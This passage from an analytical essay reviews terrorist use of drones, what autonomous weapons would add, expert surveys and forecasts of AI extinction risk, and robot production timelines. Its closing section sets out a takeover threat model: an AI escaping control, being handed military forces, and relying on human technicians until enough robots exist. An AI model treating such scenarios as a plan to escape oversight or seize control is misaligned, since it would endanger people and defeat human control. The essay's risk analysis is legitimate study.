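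The Homs attack is the more worrying of the two for civilians. It came just after an outdoor graduation ceremony, while families were still there, and the dead included 31 women and five children. Later counts put the toll at 112 or more. It is unclear how many of them the drones killed, but the attack shows how much harm explosives from the air can do to a crowd without warning or shelter.

### How the predictions turned out

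Scharre's four assumptions have had mixed results:

| Assumption in the film | The record to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments mass-produce the drones | Ukraine and Russia build millions of small attack drones a year, but for use in battle and mostly with pilots |
| No defence works | Many drones fail against prepared defenders, while most towns have no defences at all |
| States cannot keep the weapons from terrorists | Iran has supplied its allies deliberately, and most other groups have converted civilian drones |
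| Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks | Up to 2023, 79 per cent of attacks used one drone and the largest used 17 |

Scharre was too confident that governments would not want small killing drones in huge numbers, since a war in Europe created that demand within five years of his article. He has been right about coordination, since even the largest attack in Haugstvedt's data used a third as many drones as the van in the film carried. Whether states can keep weapons from terrorists has turned out to matter a little less than expected, because some states do not try and civilian shops sell a usable substitute.

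Sharkey was right that armed groups would take up drones and that copying would be easy, though it took longer than he suggested. Armed groups have mostly used drones alongside suicide bombers rather than in place of them. Islamic State, for example, used drones to guide suicide drivers to their targets. Eighteen years later, there is still no confirmed example to support his claim that autonomous weapons would need little skill.

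Wilby's prediction is harder to judge because he gave no date. Nearly nine years is a long time for "the very near future", and no terrorist group is known to have used a drone that picks its own victims. Three years after the film, a sceptic in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* was already making this complaint and questioning claims that such weapons were cheap and feasible. Slow progress so far is only modestly reassuring. *On the Horizon* describes terrorist use of drones as long plateaus interrupted by sudden bursts, and a forecast made in 2013 from the previous seven years would have missed Islamic State's use of them.

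### Why the attacks have killed so few people

One explanation is that armed groups mostly do not use drones to kill crowds. At least half of the attacks Haugstvedt studied were on military targets, and he concludes that groups do not actively seek mass casualties with drones. He and Jan Otto Jacobsen had reached the same conclusion from 440 cases in *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?*, but warned that it might not hold if the groups' preferences changed. Haugstvedt also suggests that a group that wants local support may hold back because bombing local people could lose that support and drive them to help the security forces.

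This explanation fits rebels trying to govern a territory, but not Islamic State, which massacred civilians and publicised it. The group had drones, trained operators and land where no police could reach it. Yet when it wanted to kill a crowd, it usually sent people with guns or bombs. In May 2016 its suicide bombers and car bombs killed more than 180 people in one day in the Syrian towns of Jableh and Tartus. A car can carry far more explosive than a small drone, and the group had plenty of volunteers to drive one. These easier alternatives are probably the main reason it did not use drones to massacre civilians.

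Lack of skill still limits many groups. Al-Shabaab in Somalia had drones by 2020 but, as of October 2025, had not used an armed one in an attack, according to Dass. JNIM's drone attacks increased after an experienced operator from the Azawad front joined it in 2024. Thirteen Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad region late that year, and the local branch carried out its first armed drone attacks in December. Groups seem to learn fastest from people with experience, so governments may achieve more by stopping a few such people from travelling than by trying to control every drone on sale.

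Anyone can buy a drone, so difficulty obtaining them does little to explain the absence of small attacks. It better explains the absence of large ones, because a private customer who wants several hundred drones is unusual and would be more likely to attract attention. Police have also intercepted weapons in transit. In September 2024, forces in the Somali region of Puntland arrested seven men smuggling armed drones, apparently from the Houthis to al-Shabaab.

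In countries at peace, it is hard to tell how much of the rarity of terrorist drone attacks is due to policing and how much to easier alternatives. American authorities stopped Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011 before he could attack federal buildings with remote-controlled aircraft. Terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025, so any weapon that takes months of preparation has few potential users. Attackers there tend to choose knives, vehicles and guns, which need less preparation and give the police less time to notice. If policing were the only obstacle, some drone plots would presumably have evaded the police, as plots with other weapons regularly do.

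### What autonomy would add

Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* argues that autonomous robots could create a new threat from terrorists "with scant expertise or financial resources", and gives the hypothetical example of swarms of tiny drones in crowded areas. A small group would benefit mainly from being able to use as many drones as it could obtain and hide, regardless of how many pilots it had.

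That would raise the possible death toll, though less than the film suggests. Drones killed 0.2 people each in the poorer results from Ukraine, and Aguirre assumes 0.5. At those rates, the 50 drones in the film's van would kill 10 to 25 people. The lorry attack in Nice killed several times as many. Killing 200 people would take 400 to 1,000 drones. A cell that tried it would no longer be short of pilots, but it would still have the problems of buying and moving that many weapons.

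Fewer participants would also make a plot harder to discover. Police often learn of attacks from somebody who was asked to help, and every pilot a group recruits is a possible informer. Sharkey made a related point to the Lords about dictators, whose soldiers may refuse to fire on their own people. A terrorist leader can find willing killers more easily than a dictator can get conscripts to fire, but autonomous weapons would let him carry out an attack with fewer people.

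Autonomous drones could work without a radio link, but this would be a limited change because armed groups already have ways to do it. Jamming is a common defence, and Russia claimed to have taken over six of the 13 drones in Syria electronically. However, drones on pre-programmed routes can hit a building without a pilot's signal, and the Azawad front flies some drones by fibre-optic cable. Autonomy would also let drones find people whose position the attackers did not know in advance. A swarm would still need radio, which Kallenborn and Bleek regard as a particular weakness.

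Autonomous weapons would also reduce the risk to the attacker. A suicide bomber dies and a gunman usually expects to, while a drone pilot can already stay at a distance. An autonomous weapon would let the attacker leave before it struck. This matters little to a group with many volunteers for suicide missions, but it could attract people who are willing to kill if they don't have to die or go to prison. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and the record of past attacks provides little evidence about them because most of them have never attacked anyone.

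Autonomy has drawbacks for terrorists as well. Software makes mistakes, so a group that wants to kill soldiers or one particular politician would lose control over who died. Only a group content to kill anyone can ignore this. Experienced Ukrainian drone pilots prefer to steer by hand when they can, even though their equipment is better than what a terrorist cell is likely to have.

An armed group would need more skill than it needs now to develop reliable autonomous drones itself, which may be why none is known to have done so. If armies bought such drones in large numbers, a group could avoid most of that difficulty by capturing, stealing or buying finished ones. The Houthis became the most prolific drone users in Haugstvedt's data with help from a state that had already done the engineering.

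## Surveys and forecasts: how likely and how soon

Past attacks give some idea of what terrorists may do with drones next. Human extinction has no such record, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on people's judgement. Several organisations have asked people for these judgements, but mostly about AI in general rather than robots or autonomous weapons.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article. The group emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The respondents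 know how to build AI systems, but few are likely to be experts on weapons, epidemics or how societies survive disasters.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

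The question also covers permanent loss of power, so the median for extinction alone should be no higher than 10 per cent and could be much lower.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous survey, in which the median answer from 2,778 researchers was 5 per cent. The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose much less, from about 16 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their minds.

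Wording also made a difference in the earlier survey. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the version they saw. The median answer was 10 per cent when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, and 5 per cent when it covered AI advances of any kind, even though losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but a group with firm views would not have produced this result.

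The low response rate would skew the results if worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

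People who work on these dangers give higher numbers. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a summit on existential risk was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is more alarming than the survey's median because it covers only ten years and leaves out disempowerment.

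Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This is good evidence that concern is common in the field, but weaker evidence that researchers fear extinction, since someone could want a slowdown because of fraud, unemployment or cyberattacks.

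### What forecasters think

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The participants argued with one another for months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts' was about 3 per cent. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

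The same people also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts. As a rough guide, dividing the median estimates for extinction by these figures suggests that superforecasters expected about one in six such catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts one in four.

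The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In May and June 2026 the panel considered a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, about 820 million deaths at today's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

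Combining the 2 and 10 per cent into one number requires a probability of rapid progress, and the panel's best-known figure for this was a mistake. The institute had reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. It had actually asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched events best. A forecaster who was certain of slow progress but expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would also have answered 23 per cent. The institute corrected its text after critics noticed the error, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses it at length.

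Discussion does not seem to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes weeks of structured argument among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The discussions did little to bring their views closer.

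| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
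| Worried experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Most of the rows cannot be compared directly because their outcomes differ. But the last two concern the same outcome by the same date, and one estimate is more than 160 times the other.

### The missing question about robot weapons

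None of these numbers is an estimate for killer robots. *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe: people could use it in war, it could speed up dangerous science, or people could lose control of it. The review links loss of control most directly to extinction. A researcher who answers "10 per cent" to AI Impacts may be thinking of any of these, and the answer doesn't show whether they expect drones or an engineered disease to do the killing.

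No survey or forecasting site appears to have published a probability for mass deaths from autonomous weapons or for a terrorist attack with them, though a few questions are closely related.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to question 272 AI experts in late 2025. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's reasons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Those who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5), or 12 per cent if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8 per cent picked this one, more than picked any other.

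The 21 per cent covers malware and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as killer robots, so it isn't a forecast about killer robots alone. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. A computer virus that shut down banks could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates from forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

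The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, superforecasters 70 per cent and members of the public 35 per cent. If it happened, experts thought there was an even chance that it would come by 2035, or about 31 per cent overall. They most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. People deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This is the nearest thing to an expert forecast about robot weapons, and it suggests that forecasters think military machines are more likely than terrorists' machines to cause 50 deaths.

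On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, a question by a user named Tamay is tagged "Lethal autonomous weapon", but it is part of a series on AI outcomes in general. On a related question, forecasters give a 65 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe, if one had begun, would reduce the human population by 95 per cent or more. These forecasters are far more pessimistic than those in the 2022 tournament, though a fall of exactly 95 per cent would still leave about 410 million people.

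Other researchers have ranked weapons without estimating deaths. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, 30 experts scored the possible effects of twelve technologies up to 2040. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers and puts autonomous drones in an intermediate group. Rankings like these can guide research spending, but we cannot turn them into probabilities.

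### How earlier forecasts have fared

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In April and May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.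 The institute itself concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts' respondents have also kept moving their dates earlier. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasters who weigh the evidence properly should sometimes move their dates later as well as earlier.

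People who expect rapid progress also have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, helped run a public survey of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey was meant partly to track whether events were following that kind of scenario. The average forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These results may support the scenario's early steps, but one year of test scores is little evidence that a robot economy will follow.

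A forecaster who is right about mathematics may still be wrong about whether AI will kill people. The panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent if progress is rapid, so members who underestimate progress may also underestimate the danger. But some forecasts of harm have been too high. Alvin Wilby's prediction that terrorists would soon have lethal AI has not come true after nine years.

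Nobody can check an extinction forecast in the same way. If humanity survives the century, that will be consistent with both a 20 per cent and a 0.12 per cent chance of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that some in the field reject the predictions partly because they contain so little detail about how the killing would happen. Khlaaf's objection is fair to the percentages, but it applies less well to some of the steps they depend on, such as robots replacing factory workers, which observers can check.

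The form of a question can change the answer enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. Their median was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. Experts would probably be more consistent, because they are more used to small probabilities. But a person who has never worked out a number may pick a low one from whatever scale is offered.

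The surveys are therefore useful mainly for showing what informed people believe. They show that serious concern about extinction extends beyond a handful of eccentrics. But they are a poor basis for choosing between estimates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and they cannot be used to estimate the risk from robots separately.

### When could general-purpose robots arrive?

Forecasts of advanced AI often leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could qualify without being able to do simple manual tasks. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before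 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065.

AI Impacts included physical work in its survey, but the results are hard to interpret. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but gave a date of 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 56-year gap makes little sense. Differences in wording explain part of it, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the rest.

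*AI 2027* puts superhuman AI at the end of 2027 and the robot economy in 2030. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later. By the start of 2026 they had moved their forecasts to the early 2030s for AI that can do all coding and to about 2034 for superintelligence. The delay does not affect their main argument about robots, which is that they expect AI better than any engineer to design the machines, train them in simulation and organise the factories. Governments could convert car plants, as the United States did in the Second World War to make aircraft and tanks.

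Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks company chiefs' claims that humanoids will soon be everywhere "are just not plausible", according to the blog Robots in Life. His main argument is that nobody has a store of touch data comparable to the text and images that made chatbots possible. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, which people use constantly to adjust their grip, but robot makers mostly train their machines on video, which does not record what the hand felt. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) similarly says that the speed of progress will depend on good training data and a better understanding of the physical world.

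Both sides could be right, because Brooks is judging what human engineers can do with today's methods, while *AI 2027* assumes that much cleverer AI has replaced those engineers. The main question is whether intelligence can make up for missing data. An AI might invent a better artificial skin in a week, but it would still need robots to practise with it. *AI 2027* assumes that this takes a few years at most. Robots' poor results on long household jobs support Brooks for now, but their rapid improvement in simulation supports the faster timeline in *AI 2027*.

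Some intermediate forecasts are less useful than they look. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters give a 74 per cent chance that such a robot, able to learn new tasks from video, will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. A robot that learned to fold shirts from a video might qualify but be useless in a power station. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, who expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade.

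### Robots sold and robots forecast

Very few humanoid robots have been sold so far. Morgan Stanley's estimate for last year was no more than 12,000, and Robots in Life says companies have shipped over 15,000. Factories install more than half a million conventional industrial robots a year, but mostly for fixed jobs.

Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). This projection may be too high, because the 2026 figure is at least seven times last year's sales and banks earn money from investors' interest in new industries. If shipments followed the projection and kept growing at the same rate, total shipments in 2035 would pass 36 million, roughly the number an AI would need to replace essential workers. The bank expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. At that price,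 parts for 36 million would cost about $600 billion, far less than the trillions needed for a drone attack on everyone.

Those machines might not be able to do the work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can do most manual tasks and examine how quickly factories and suppliers could produce them. They expect almost unlimited demand, because billions of people do physical work, but point out that robots cannot be copied like software. Each robot needs motors, gears and batteries, and a shortage of one part can delay production.

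Sceptics have made mistakes too. In *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, State of AI Report admits that it wrongly expected investment to fade. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI Report still thinks the evidence of useful work is thin. Investment is a poor measure of useful work because investors pay for what they hope robots will do.

### Why the order matters

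If autonomous weapons become common years before anyone builds an AI capable of escaping control, only people will be able to launch them in large numbers during those years. The main dangers then will be massacres, terrorism and escalating wars. The weapons will also give governments a reason to build defences, which might still be in place when more capable AI arrives.

If advanced AI arrives before robot weapons are widespread, armies may use it to design the weapons, choose the tactics and run the communications. The weapons would then depend from the start on a system that people might lose control of. An AI would not need to seize an army to take over, because governments would already have given it one. A long period of wars with simpler robots could also lead to this result if each side gave its AI more authority in order to keep up.

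Slower progress in AI would give people more time to make it safe, but it could also remove one of the main obstacles to an AI operating without human help, because more general-purpose robots might exist by then. An AI that escaped control while there were few of these robots would still need human technicians. *AI 2027*'s original timetable has superhuman AI arriving when Bank of America's projection implies fewer than 300,000 humanoids in the world, under 1 per cent of the 36 million. The AI would have to keep people's cooperation while it built the rest. If advanced AI arrived in the 2040s instead, as the latest AI Impacts survey suggests, tens of millions of robots might already be working in power stations, mines and factories.
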